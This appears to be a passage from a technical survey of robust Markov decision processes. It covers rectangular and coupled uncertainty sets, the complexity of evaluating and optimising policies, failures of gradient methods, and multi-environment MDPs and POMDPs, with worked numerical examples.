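With an (s,a)-rectangular set, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic. Once v* is known, each action in a state has its own worst-case value, such as the 4.5 and the 5 above. Randomising gives a weighted average of these values, which never exceeds the largest. Memory does not help either, because the worst distributions for all the state-action pairs together form a single table in U, and memory gives no advantage when the table is known. The best that any policy can achieve under that table is v*, so no policy can guarantee more than v* over U.

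With an s-rectangular set, Nature must choose one combination of distributions for all the actions in a state, and the designer can exploit this by randomising. In the three-state instance, always taking the same action has a worst-case value of 0, whereas choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that the designer never needs to mix more than dim U(s) + 1 actions in a state. Here the only unknown is p, so two actions would be enough even if the state had a hundred.

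The best probabilities for choosing between actions can be irrational even when the problem is specified with rational numbers. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, γ = 1/2 and p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Action 1 succeeds with probability p and is then worth 1, and action 2 succeeds with probability 1 − p and is then worth 2. After a failure, the designer tries again. The best policy chooses action 1 with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73.

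Stationary policies are certain to be good enough for an s-rectangular set only if the set is also closed and convex, where convex means that every mixture of two tables in the set is also in the set. By the minimax theorem, the set then contains a table under which no policy can do better than v*. In the three-state instance, this is the table with p = 1/2. If p can only be 0 or 1, this table is missing, and the policy that learns from its first step guarantees 4.29. Robust value iteration still returns 2.37, the best that a stationary policy can guarantee.

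If an s-rectangular set is closed and convex, a designer who must commit to a policy before Nature chooses a table can guarantee as much in the worst case as one who sees the table first. (s,a)-rectangular sets have this property even if they are not convex.

### How hard the exact problem is

Iteration gets as close to v* as the designer likes. Complexity theory studies an exact version, the threshold problem, which is to decide whether any policy has a worst-case value of at least a given number κ. For a single known table, this problem is in P.

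Suilen and Pérez study convex sets defined by linear inequalities, which include intervals around each probability as well as L1 and L∞ balls. Earlier work had shown that if the input lists every corner of the set, the (s,a)-rectangular problem is in both NP and coNP, the class in which every "no" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Inequalities are the usual format in practice, and they can be exponentially shorter than a list of corners. For example, a box in n dimensions needs only 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ corners.

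For (s,a)-rectangular sets in this format, the linear program for policy evaluation has polynomial size, so evaluating a deterministic policy is in P. The threshold problem is therefore in NP, because some deterministic policy is optimal and a deterministic policy that meets the threshold is a certificate that the linear program can check.

Suilen and Pérez also show that the threshold problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game. In a parity game, two players move a token forever around a finite graph with numbered nodes, and the winner depends on whether the largest number visited infinitely often is even or odd. The best known algorithms are only slightly slower than polynomial, but whether a polynomial one exists is a long-standing open question. The proof uses a known translation of parity games into games with discounted payoffs, then builds a robust MDP in which U(s,a)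 contains every distribution over the states that the opponent could move to, so that Nature plays the opponent. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would therefore solve parity games in polynomial time. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than a proof of NP-hardness, and the problem's exact complexity remains open.

If the discount factor γ is fixed, policy iteration runs in polynomial time. This guarantee requires a fixed γ because the bound on the number of rounds contains 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ can be written in about 50 binary digits, but 1/(1 − γ) is then about 10¹⁵. Any hard instances must therefore have discount factors very close to 1. The bound is also loose. For the 625-pair Frozen Lake problem, with four possible moves, it allows more than 100 million rounds, but the actual runs took between 5 and 7.

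For an ordinary MDP, a linear program of polynomial size finds the optimal policy directly. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for (s,a)-rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities, but it needs a separate block of variables for every deterministic policy, or about a trillion blocks with 20 states and four actions. A general polynomial-time method for writing a linear program for these sets would also settle the question about parity games.

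For s-rectangular sets, the certificate argument fails because the optimal odds may be irrational. Suilen and Pérez instead express the threshold problem as the statement that there are real-valued odds x and values v, with v at least κ in the starting state, such that v satisfies the evaluation constraints for every table in the set. Known algorithms can decide statements of this form using polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. This is an upper bound, so the problem may be easier.

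### Which sets the method needs

Rectangularity is a strong assumption, since it rules out any unknown quantity that affects two states. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) asked whether any weaker assumption would still allow dynamic programming, which means solving a problem through equations that link the value of each state to the values of the next ones.

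A small example shows how the method can fail. Suppose there are two states and one action. The next step earns a reward of 1 with probability p from state s and with probability 1 − p from state t. Let γ = 0, so that only this step counts, and let the process start in either state with equal probability. The expected return is 1/2 whatever p is, so the true worst case is 1/2. But the step-by-step calculation minimises over p separately for each state, with p = 0 in s and p = 1 in t. This gives both states a value of 0, so the computed worst case is 0. If only state s offered a reward, the true and computed worst cases would both be 0.

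Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore call a set compatible with dynamic programming if the state-by-state equation gives the correct worst-case return for every stationary policy, choice of rewards, discount factor from 0 to below 1, and starting distribution. They prove that a closed, convex set is compatible exactly when it is s-rectangular. The equation that minimises separately for each action works in all these cases only if the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

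The proof shows that compatibility is equivalent to a condition called simultaneous solvability. For any numbers assigned to the possible transitions, at least one table in U must minimise the total for every state. The example above fails this condition because its two states need different values of p. A convex set that meets the condition must contain every combination of its rows.

A set that is not convex can allow dynamic programming without being rectangular. For example, with two states and one action, a model is a pair (p, q), where p is the probability of moving to the first state from the first state and q is the probability of moving there from the second. The set containing (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) and (1/2, 1/2) is not rectangular, because it includes (0,0) and (1/2, 1/2) but not (0, 1/2). Dynamic programming still works because at least one of the other four models is always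 at least as bad for the designer as (1/2, 1/2).

Restricting the rewards also allows dynamic programming on more sets. In an r-rectangular set, each row of the table is a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions, which vary independently, so one unknown distribution can affect many states. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, dynamic programming evaluates every stationary policy correctly on such sets. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that each stationary policy's guarantee is then the same as on the smallest rectangular set containing the r-rectangular one. Linking the states this way therefore describes the designer's knowledge more accurately without improving any of these guarantees.

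The theorem covers only one method, and Grand-Clément and colleagues do not claim that no method works for other sets. Approximate or specialised algorithms may still handle a coupled set, although evaluating a policy is NP-hard for coupled sets in general. Grand-Clément's later notes derive rectangularity from a different requirement, that one policy be optimal from every starting distribution. With at least two states and two actions, a closed, convex set meets this requirement for all rewards and discount factors exactly when it is s-rectangular. Without rectangularity, the best policy can depend on where the process is likely to start.

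### Fixed and changing environments

So far, Nature has chosen one table and kept it for all time. This suits an unknown constant, such as the mass of a vehicle. For conditions that may change from step to step, such as weather or customer demand, it is more natural to let Nature choose a new table from U at each step.

In a closed, convex, s-rectangular set, Nature's freedom to change the table over time does not affect the best worst-case value. Once the designer commits to a stationary policy, Nature faces an ordinary MDP, in which some stationary reply is optimal. Nature therefore gains nothing by changing the table against the optimal policy, and the guarantee is v* whether the table is fixed or changes. Knowing that the environment is fixed does not raise the best guarantee either, even if the policy can learn.

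Without convexity, letting Nature choose p again at every step can lower the guarantee. In the three-state instance with p equal to 0 or 1, the learning policy guarantees 4.29 when p is fixed, because its first step reveals p. If Nature can choose p again at every step, the first step reveals nothing about the next one. Suppose Nature sets p by a fair coin toss each time. Every policy then reaches G half the time and has an expected return of 2.37, so for each policy some sequence of values for p gives a return of at most 2.37. The best guarantee falls to 2.37, the same as if p could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

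If the environment can change between steps, the coupling between states may no longer restrict Nature. When Nature chooses a table after seeing the current state, only that state's row affects the next step, so Nature can pick the worst row available. In the two-state example, it can use p = 0 in s and p = 1 in t, which lowers the worst-case return from 1/2 to 0. The smallest s-rectangular set containing U then describes the problem exactly. If the unknown quantity is fixed, computing with the rectangular set still gives a valid guarantee, but it can be much lower than the true worst case.

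## Sets in which one unknown affects many states

The previous section's two-state example shows how much the guaranteed reward can fall when a designer encloses a coupled set in a rectangular one. One state gives a reward of 1 with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is the same unknown number between 0 and 1. If the process visits each state once, the expected total is 1 whatever p is. The rectangular enclosure allows p to differ between the two states, so the worst-case expected total is 0.

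An error of this size can change the decision. If the designer could skip both states for a guaranteed reward of 0.1, the rectangular calculation would lead them to do so, even though visiting the states has an expected return of 1 under every model in the set.

A shared unknown also lets a policy hedge. In an example from Grand-Clément, state s gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p. In state t, the designer can decline a bet and receive 0, or accept it and win 1 with probability p and lose 1 otherwise. The process starts in s or t with equal probability, and only the first step counts. Always declining gives an expected return of (1 − p)/2 and always accepting gives p/2, so each can fall to 0. Accepting half the time gives exactly 1/4 for every p, because the expected reward from the bet rises with p while the expected reward in s falls. Over the rectangular enclosure, the best guarantee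 is 0. If the process is certain to start in t, hedging has no benefit and the designer should always decline.

With many states, most models in the enclosure are ones the designer never thought possible. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) considers sets that limit the total error in the table, and shows that the share of the rectangular enclosure such a set fills shrinks exponentially with the number of states. For comparison, a circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of the cube around it. Volume is an indirect measure of conservatism, since the worst-case value depends on a single table. But the extra volume lies mostly near the corners, where many errors are large at once and the policy can do worst.

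### Evaluating one policy is already hard

Keeping the coupling can make the problem intractable even when the decision-maker has no choices to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors that starts from the problem of deciding whether a directed graph contains a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route along the arrows that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. This problem is NP-hard.

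Given a directed graph with n vertices, let each vertex be a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. The process begins at a chosen start vertex and earns 1 every time it is there, including at time 0, and nothing elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every transition table that moves only along the graph's arrows and is doubly stochastic, meaning that each row and each column sums to 1. The row condition holds for any transition table, but the column condition couples the states, because if one state sends more probability to a vertex, the others must send less. The set is convex, and a short list of linear constraints describes it.

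Nature wants to keep the process away from the start for as long as possible. Let τ be the number of steps before the process first returns. Each return begins the same problem again, so the return R satisfies R = 1 + E[γ^τ] R, which gives

R = 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]).

The column condition limits how long Nature can delay. In the long run, a doubly stochastic process spends equal time in all the vertices that it can reach from the start. The average of τ is therefore the number of those vertices, which is at most n. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, Jensen's inequality says that its average is at least γ raised to the average of τ. Hence

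E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^E[τ] ≥ γ^n, and so R ≥ 1/(1 − γ^n).

Equality requires τ to be exactly n every time.

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, Nature can follow it, so τ is always n and R equals the bound. For the converse, suppose some table in the set reaches the bound. By Birkhoff's theorem, this table is a weighted average of permutation matrices, in which each vertex has exactly one arrow out and one arrow in. Each permutation matrix uses only arrows of the graph and divides the vertices into separate loops. If the loop through the start had fewer than n vertices, the process could follow that loop and return early, which contradicts τ = n. The loop therefore contains all n vertices and is a Hamiltonian cycle.

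With four vertices and γ = 0.9, a Hamiltonian cycle gives a worst-case return of 2.91. If the starting vertex lies on a loop of three vertices and the fourth leads only to itself, the return is 3.69. An algorithm that could decide whether the worst-case return is at most 1/(1 − γ^n) for a graph with n vertices would therefore decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, so evaluating a fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard.

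Dropping the column condition makes the set rectangular and the calculation fast, but gives a return of 1 instead of the correct 2.91. With every arrow available, Nature leaves the start and never comes back. For general sets, even approximating the worst-case return is NP-hard, according to a proof by Wiesemann et al. that Kitamura et al. and Kumar et al. cite.

### Shared factors

Some coupled sets have enough structure to avoid this hardness. In medicine, for example, a patient's genetics can affect how a disease develops at every stage, so errors in the estimated transitions are related. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, represent such links with the r-rectangular sets mentioned in the previous section, whose rows mix r unknown distributions, called factors, with known weights u:

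P(s, a, ·) = u₁(s, a) w₁ + … + u_r(s, a) w_r.

The factors must vary independently. Without that requirement, this form could describe any uncertainty set by using one factor per state-action pair, so it would not make the problem easier.

If rewards depend only on the current state and action, an r-rectangular problem can be rewritten as an (s,a)-rectangular one with r extra states. From state s, action a leads to extra state i with known probability uᵢ(s, a), and from there the process moves to an ordinary state according to wᵢ. Only the transitions out of the extra states are uncertain, and each wᵢ varies independently within its own set. Each original step takes two steps in the new problem, so the discount factor becomes √γ.

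The extra states also explain why, under this condition on rewards, the rectangular enclosure leaves every stationary policy's guarantee unchanged. For any list of values, the same choice of wᵢ gives the lowest expected value in every state that uses it, so choosing wᵢ separately in each state cannot lower the guarantee.

Goyal and Grand-Clément found in two examples that their factor sets produced policies with better worst-case and nominal returns than the s-rectangular sets they used for comparison. By the equivalence above, the rectangular enclosure of each factor set would have led to equally good policies. The improvement must therefore have come from which tables the sets contained, not from the links between states.

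If rewards also depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with one factor. Grand-Clément proves this using another graph problem, finding the largest clique, where a clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to one another. The next vertex is always drawn from the same unknown distribution p, whatever the current vertex is. A move earns 0 if an edge joins its two vertices and 1 otherwise. If Nature spreads p evenly over a clique of k vertices, a move earns 1 only when it repeats the same vertex, which happens with probability 1/k. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, Nature does best by choosing the largest clique, so the worst-case return gives the size of that clique. The problem is hard because p determines both ends of a move, so the expected reward contains products of unknown probabilities. The expected reward would be linear in p if rewards depended only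 on the current vertex.

Memory can also help in such problems. In Grand-Clément's two-state example with one factor, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33 when γ = 0.9. A policy that uses the first state drawn from p as evidence about p to adjust its later actions guarantees −2.66.

### A limited number of deviations

Another way to couple states is to limit the number of departures from the nominal table. The Lightning Does Not Strike Twice model allows at most K departures during a run. Suppose that each of ten stages gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and that a departure lowers this probability to 0.5. The nominal expected total is 9. A rectangular set allows a departure at every stage, so its worst-case expected total is 5. With at most two departures, the worst case is 8.2.

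Step-by-step computation works here if the state also records how many departures Nature has made. This needs K + 1 copies of each original state.

The k-rectangular sets generalise the idea. In a coupled set, learning the exact transition probabilities of the states visited so far narrows down what is possible in the remaining states. The set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most k different narrowed sets can result. The designer can restore step-by-step computation by adding a label for the current narrowed set to the state, which gives at most k times as many states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. A set with a limit of K departures has k = K + 1.

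To use the label, the policy must observe the probabilities that Nature chose as well as the state that followed. A shopkeeper who makes no sale one day would need to know whether the chance of a sale had been 90% or 50%. In most applications nobody can observe this. The theory also assumes a finite number of steps with no state visited twice, and Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend the theory to an infinite horizon. It also does not cover the two-state example that opened this section, because learning p in the first state fixes the probability in the second. Since p can take infinitely many values, no finite k is large enough.

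### One limit on the total error

The sets studied by Kumar and colleagues place one limit β on the error in the whole table:

U = { P : ‖P − P̂‖_p ≤ β, and every row sums to 1 }.

Here p is a fixed number that determines how the errors combine. With p = 2, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors in other states.

Kumar and colleagues divide this set into simpler ones. Let b(s, a) be the largest error allowed in the row for state s and action a. For fixed b, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and U is the union of these sets over every b whose own norm is at most β. Nature's problem is then to divide an error budget among the rows and to do as much damage as possible with each share. Earlier work had shown that, for fixed b, the worst table changes every row in the same direction k, scaled by b(s, a). Substituting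 this form gives

worst-case return = R(π, P̂) − γ · max over b and k of ⟨k, v⟩⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩).

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Here v lists the policy's values in the nominal model, d lists its expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and v_b lists the values it would have if b were the reward. Everything in the formula except b and k comes from the nominal model.

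If β is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the two choices can be made separately. With p = 2, Nature then divides its budget in proportion to how often the policy visits each pair. If the policy visits n pairs equally often, the loss is about √n times smaller than over the rectangular enclosure. With 100 pairs, the rectangular calculation would overstate the loss about tenfold.

It is still unclear whether every problem of this kind can be solved efficiently. Kumar and colleagues argue that the hardness proof by Wiesemann and co-authors does not apply, because it needs a set with many linear constraints and the set they study has a single limit on the error. They describe the class as "potentially tractable" and report that their evaluation methods clearly outperform brute force. But ruling out one hardness proof does not provide an efficient algorithm, and the joint maximisation over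 b and k is not concave, so standard convex methods do not solve it directly. The analysis also assumes that β is small enough for every table in U to have valid probabilities. If the nominal table contains a zero, as it does in most grid worlds, no positive β satisfies this.

### Where gradient methods get stuck

A popular method for finding a good policy over a coupled set is projected subgradient descent. It finds the worst model for the current policy, changes the policy's action probabilities slightly in the direction that most improves its performance in that model, restores them to valid probabilities, and repeats. If the set is a short list of models, finding the worst one only requires evaluating the policy in each.

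With a single known model, if the process can start in any state, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal. This property, called gradient dominance, is why gradient methods work in that setting. Several papers claimed that the property also holds for the worst-case return over any closed and bounded uncertainty set. Kumar and colleagues, for example, cite a guarantee that gradient methods come within ε of the optimum after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴.

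*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the claim is false even with two models. An earlier erratum had acknowledged errors in the proofs but gave no counterexample. The paper's counterexample has three states, two actions and two deterministic tables, and each move out of one of the states has a cost of 1. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always choosing the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Yet every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost. If the method starts from the second policy with a sufficiently small step size η, every action probability stays within 3η of its starting value.

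The policy gets stuck because its cost is the same in both models. If the cost were strictly higher in one model, only that model would matter for small changes, and gradient dominance within it would guarantee an improvement. When the costs are equal, a change that lowers the cost in one model can raise it in the other, which raises the worst-case cost.

Better step sizes or repeated restarts cannot solve the problem in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard for finite lists of transition tables, even though each gradient is easy to compute. They also show that gradient dominance holds if either every policy has a unique worst transition table or every policy has a robust action-value function, meaning a single list of worst-case values for each action in each state. The table gives the status of each case in their 2026 paper, assuming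 the process can start in any state.

| Uncertainty set | Can gradient descent find a nearly optimal policy efficiently? |
|---|---|
| One worst table for each policy | Yes |
| (s,a)-rectangular, or r-rectangular with costs that ignore the next state | Yes |
| Finite list of transition tables | Not in general; NP-hard |
| Finite (s,a)-rectangular transitions with a finite, coupled list of costs | Not in general; NP-hard |
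| s-rectangular | Open |

Value iteration already solves convex s-rectangular problems, so the question is open only for gradient methods. The general guarantee that Kumar and colleagues cite no longer supports gradient descent on their sets, although the counterexample does not show that gradient descent fails there.

### Relaxing a parametric model

A designer can also accept a rectangular enclosure but use the shared unknowns to make it as small as possible. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker do this in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* for parametric models, in which each transition probability is a known formula in a few unknown parameters. In one of their examples, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command arrives is a known combination of the channels' unknown reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂.

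The method first estimates a confidence interval for each distinct formula, pooling the data from all transitions that share it. It then keeps only the parameter values that are consistent with every interval. Suppose the intervals are 0.6 to 0.8 for θ₁ and 0.5 to 0.6 for the average of θ₁ and θ₂. Then θ₂ must lie between 0.2 and 0.6, even if the rover has never visited a position that depends on θ₂ alone.

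Solving the resulting coupled problem exactly is intractable in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues compare three rectangular sets that contain it.

- *Separate choices* lets Nature pick a different consistent parameter vector for each state-action pair. This requires a linear program for every pair in every round of value iteration, unless the corners of the parameter region are few enough to list in advance.
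- *Tightened intervals* computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over the consistent parameters. This takes two linear programs per formula, once, after which each round is as fast as with ordinary intervals.
- *Parameter box* computes a range for each parameter alone and derives the intervals from those ranges. It needs only two linear programs per parameter, but discards any relationship between the parameters.

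The set of separate choices lies inside the set of tightened intervals, which lies inside both the parameter box and the set given by the original pooled intervals. Neither of those two sets always contains the other. If the formulas contain products of parameters, bounding each product with linear inequalities keeps the calculations linear.

None of these sets restores the link between states. If data showed that p in the opening example lay between 0.4 and 0.6, even separate choices would give a worst case of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although the true total is 1. The improvement from 0 to 0.8 comes entirely from narrowing the range of p.

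In the main test, Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 runs of each benchmark and built every set from the same data at 99.9% confidence. They then computed the lowest and highest values that each set allowed for the true model's optimal policy. The table gives the difference between these values as a fraction of the true value, followed by the total running time.

| Benchmark | States | Pooled intervals | Parameter box | Tightened intervals | Separate choices |
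|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.36; 688 s | 0.47; 878 s | 0.12; 883 s | 0.09; 4,464 s |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 1.42; 2,169 s | 1.42; 2,554 s | 0.06; 2,306 s | over 2 hours |
| Engagement | 1,994 | 0.26; 5 s | 127; 4 s | 0.12; 1 s | 0.12; 2 s |
| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 3.39; 21 s | 0.22; 666 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

Tightened intervals usually gave the best balance between the strength of the guarantee and computing time. On the rover benchmark, pooled intervals guaranteed only that the probability of success was at least 0, while tightened intervals guaranteed at least 0.599 and took about 6% more computing time. Tightened intervals failed on the largest parallel betting model because it has 185,209 distinct formulas, each needing two linear programs. The parameter box still worked on that model because it has only three parameters, but on the engagement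 benchmark the box was far worse than the pooled intervals it started from.

These gains depend on knowing the right formulas. If the formulas are wrong, there may be no parameter values that fit all the intervals. With correct formulas and 99.9% confidence, this happens with probability at most 0.1%, so finding no such values is strong evidence against the model. The designer can then return to separate intervals for each transition, which do not rely on the formulas.

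The results also limit how much an exact solution of the coupled problem could add. For any policy, the coupled set's values lie within the range that each enclosure allows. On the rover benchmark, tightened intervals put the tested policy's probability of success between 0.599 and 0.635, so an exact calculation from the same data could raise its guarantee by at most 0.036. With fewer runs, the intervals would be wider, and ignoring the link between states could lower the guarantee by much more.

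## From one possible environment to two, three and many

The simplest way to measure the size of an uncertainty set is to count its models. The three-state instance, where p is either 0 or 1, shows what changes when the set grows from one model to two.

### What one remembered outcome is worth

As calculated earlier for γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37 and a policy that remembers its first outcome guarantees 4.29. A designer who knew p could guarantee 4.74. Without knowing p, no policy can guarantee more than 4.29. Any first action reaches G in one of the two models and B in the other, so its average success rate over the models is 1/2. After that, a policy can at best reach G every time, so its average return over the two models is at most γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)) ≈ 4.29. The policy's guarantee is the lower of its returns in the two models, so it cannot exceed this average.

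Not knowing the model thus lowers the return that a policy with memory can guarantee by γ/2, or 0.45, which is the discounted value of half a reward. This loss stays below 0.5 however close γ is to 1. At γ = 0.99, even with only two models, memory nearly doubles the guaranteed return, from 24.87 to 49.25. The return achievable when the model is known is 49.75, so a stationary policy gives up half of it and a policy with memory gives up 1%.

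How much memory helps depends on how quickly the policy can distinguish the models. Suppose instead that p is either 0.4 or 0.6. Each visit to the starting state now gives only weak evidence, and the best policy follows the majority of past outcomes, tossing a coin to break ties. At γ = 0.9 the best stationary policy still guarantees 2.37, the voting policy guarantees 2.49, and knowing p would give 2.84. Memory now closes about a quarter of the gap between the stationary policy and knowing p, compared with about four fifths when one outcome identifies the model, because discounting has removed most of the value of a correct choice by the time the vote is reliable.

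Discounting also limits how long a policy needs to keep learning. Grand-Clément shows that a policy can come within any chosen distance of the best guarantee by using its memory for a fixed number of steps and then following a stationary policy. In the three-state instance with γ = 0.9, 66 steps are enough to come within 0.01, because the discounted rewards after that total less than 0.01.

### Two Markov decision processes

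A multiple-environment MDP is a list of MDPs that share their states and actions but have different transition tables. Raskin and Sankur's *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the example of a treatment guideline for two populations of patients, when doctors cannot tell which population a patient belongs to. The guideline may react to how the patient responds, but it has to be good enough for both populations. Their analysis covers lists of two MDPs and concentrates on undiscounted goals, such as reaching a healthy state.

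For two environments, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in both. If a transition is possible in only one environment, seeing it reveals the environment, and the policy can then act optimally for that environment.

1. Find the states from which the goal can be reached with probability 1 in each environment taken separately.
2. Delete every action that could lead outside those states in either environment.
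3. Check that each environment, taken separately, still has a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1. If not, answer no.
4. Otherwise, choose at every step between the two policies by a fair coin toss.

The mixed policy works because it never enters a state from which the goal is out of reach. In any stretch of steps as long as the number of states, there is some chance that the coin picks the right policy every time and that this policy reaches the goal. If that doesn't happen, there is another chance in the next stretch. Similarly, if one of two buttons opens a door and the other does nothing, a person can press them at random until the door opens.

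If the wrong button locks the door for good, no policy succeeds with probability 1 in both environments. A policy may still get as close to 1 as the designer likes if it can gather evidence first. Suppose a gauge beside the buttons shows red with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, and the policy may read it as often as it wants. By the bound that Raskin and Sankur use, an error probability of at most ε needs about

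2 ln(1/ε) / (difference between the two probabilities)²

readings. That is 150 readings for 95% reliability and 346 for 99.9%. Halving the difference would quadruple both numbers. Each policy can be improved by reading the gauge longer, so no policy is best. This cannot happen with discounted rewards, for which Grand-Clément proves that an optimal policy always exists.

Even when a best policy exists, it may need unlimited memory. Suppose that after each reading there is some chance that the policy must choose a button immediately. To maximise the sum of its two success probabilities, it has to pick the button that the whole record favours. The evidence for either environment can build up without limit and then reverse, so the policy needs unbounded counters. A policy with finite memory will eventually treat two records alike although they call for different buttons. Raskin and Sankur also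 prove that finite memory is enough to approximate any achievable pair of probabilities, so the resulting loss can be made as small as desired.

Both questions so far, reaching the goal with certainty and getting arbitrarily close to certainty, can be decided in polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-hard when the target is a specific probability, such as 5/6 in each environment. Raskin and Sankur prove this by reduction from product-partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal products.

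Both environments are a corridor with one room for each number v on the list, and in each room the policy chooses action a or b. In the first environment, a leads to the next room with probability 1/v and otherwise to an exit, while b always leads to the next room. In the second environment, the actions swap roles. A deterministic policy therefore splits the numbers into those where it plays a and those where it plays b. Its probability of walking the whole corridor is 1 divided by the product of the numbers where it plays a in the first environment, and 1 divided by the product of the numbers where it plays b in the second.

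Let the goal be the exit, and let V be the product of all the numbers. (If the goal were the far end of the corridor, a single coin toss between "always a" and "always b" would easily achieve high probabilities.) The chances x and y of missing the exit in the two environments satisfy xy = 1/V, so their sum is at least 2/√V, with equality only when x = y. Randomising takes a weighted average of such pairs, so it cannot bring the sum below this minimum. A policy that reaches the exit with probability at least 1 − 1/√V in both environments must therefore have x = y, so the two groups have equal products.

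For the numbers 2, 3 and 6, the threshold is 5/6, and the policy that separates 6 from 2 and 3 reaches it. For 2 and 8, the threshold is 0.75. The most even split gives exit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.875, and tossing a coin between that split and its mirror image raises the lower figure only to 0.6875, still below the threshold. So an algorithm that decided the threshold question quickly would also solve product-partition quickly. Raskin and Sankur show that the approximate version, which allows a small error in the probabilities, is NP-hard too.

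### Lists of any length

*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) extends the analysis to longer lists. It covers Rabin objectives, a broad class of long-run goals that includes reaching a state, avoiding a state forever and visiting a state infinitely often. A list of MDPs is a special kind of partially observable MDP (POMDP), a model in which the policy sees only a signal that may be the same in several states. With a list of MDPs, the policy sees the state but not which table is in force.

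Although uncertainty about the hidden state in a POMDP can shrink and grow again, a policy facing a fixed list of environments never has to reconsider one it has ruled out. Suilen calls this monotonic information gain, and the algorithm depends on it. When a transition rules out at least one environment, the algorithm solves the smaller problem for the remaining environments and marks the transition as good or bad. With n environments, these recursive calls are nested at most n deep. The algorithm can reuse memory after each call, so it needs only polynomial memory, although it may take exponential time.

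The length of the list matters because each non-empty subset of environments is a possible state of knowledge. Three environments have seven such subsets, and 20 have more than a million. For a fixed number of environments, the number of subsets is a constant factor, and the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. Suilen mentions the code-breaking game Mastermind as an example of a multiple-environment MDP. With four positions and six colours, there are 1,296 environments, one for each secret code.

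The table compares two problems, reaching a goal with probability 1 and guaranteeing a given expected return over a fixed number of steps. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and EXPTIME-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

| What the policy faces | Goal with probability 1 | Given return over a fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| One MDP | P | P |
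| Two MDPs | P | NP-hard |
| Any fixed number of MDPs, at least two | P | NP-hard |
| A list of any length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One POMDP | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Going from one model to two already makes exact returns hard to optimise, but it is still easy to decide whether a goal can be reached with certainty. That depends only on which transitions are possible. Whether a policy can achieve a particular return also depends on the exact probabilities, which multiply along a path, and the corridor example turns those products into a hard arithmetic problem.

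Restricting the search to stationary policies, which use no memory, does not necessarily make it easier. As the previous section noted, finding a nearly optimal stationary policy for a finite list of environments is itself NP-hard.

### When the state is only partly visible

In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove that computing the best worst-case return for a list of POMDPs over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. Having several possible models therefore does not raise the problem's complexity class, although the last two rows of the table suggest that it might.

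Brice and colleagues begin their proof by bounding how much randomisation a policy needs. A deterministic policy, which uses no randomisation, has one expected return per environment, so with n environments it corresponds to a point in n dimensions. Choosing at random among deterministic policies at the start gives a weighted average of their points. Brice and colleagues show that choosing among n such policies is always enough to match the best guarantee. With two possible environments, a designer can prepare two deterministic policies and pick one at random, with suitable probabilities, before starting.

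The policies worth mixing need not be the best ones for any single environment. In a one-step example from the same paper, action b is best in the first environment and action a is best in the second. A fair coin toss between a and b guarantees 0.5. Two other actions, c and d, are not best in either environment, yet a fair coin toss between them guarantees 0.75. Solving each environment separately and mixing the solutions would miss this policy.

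A deterministic policy can still take exponential space to write down, because it specifies an action for every sequence of observations. The polynomial-memory algorithm therefore explores the n policies piece by piece without storing them. Brice and colleagues also describe a faster practical algorithm, which may use exponential memory, and report that it clearly outperformed the only earlier exact algorithm on standard benchmarks. No such algorithm exists for exact returns over an infinite horizon, because that problem is undecidable even for a single POMDP.

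Having several possible models makes an MDP much harder to solve, but not a POMDP. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, trace the difference to the effect of choosing the environment by a hidden random draw. By the minimax theorem, the best guarantee against the worst environment equals the best average return under the least favourable probability distribution over environments. A hidden draw from a list of POMDPs gives a larger POMDP, whose hidden state includes the identity of the environment, but a hidden draw from a list of MDPs does not give an MDP, because the policy cannot see which environment was drawn.

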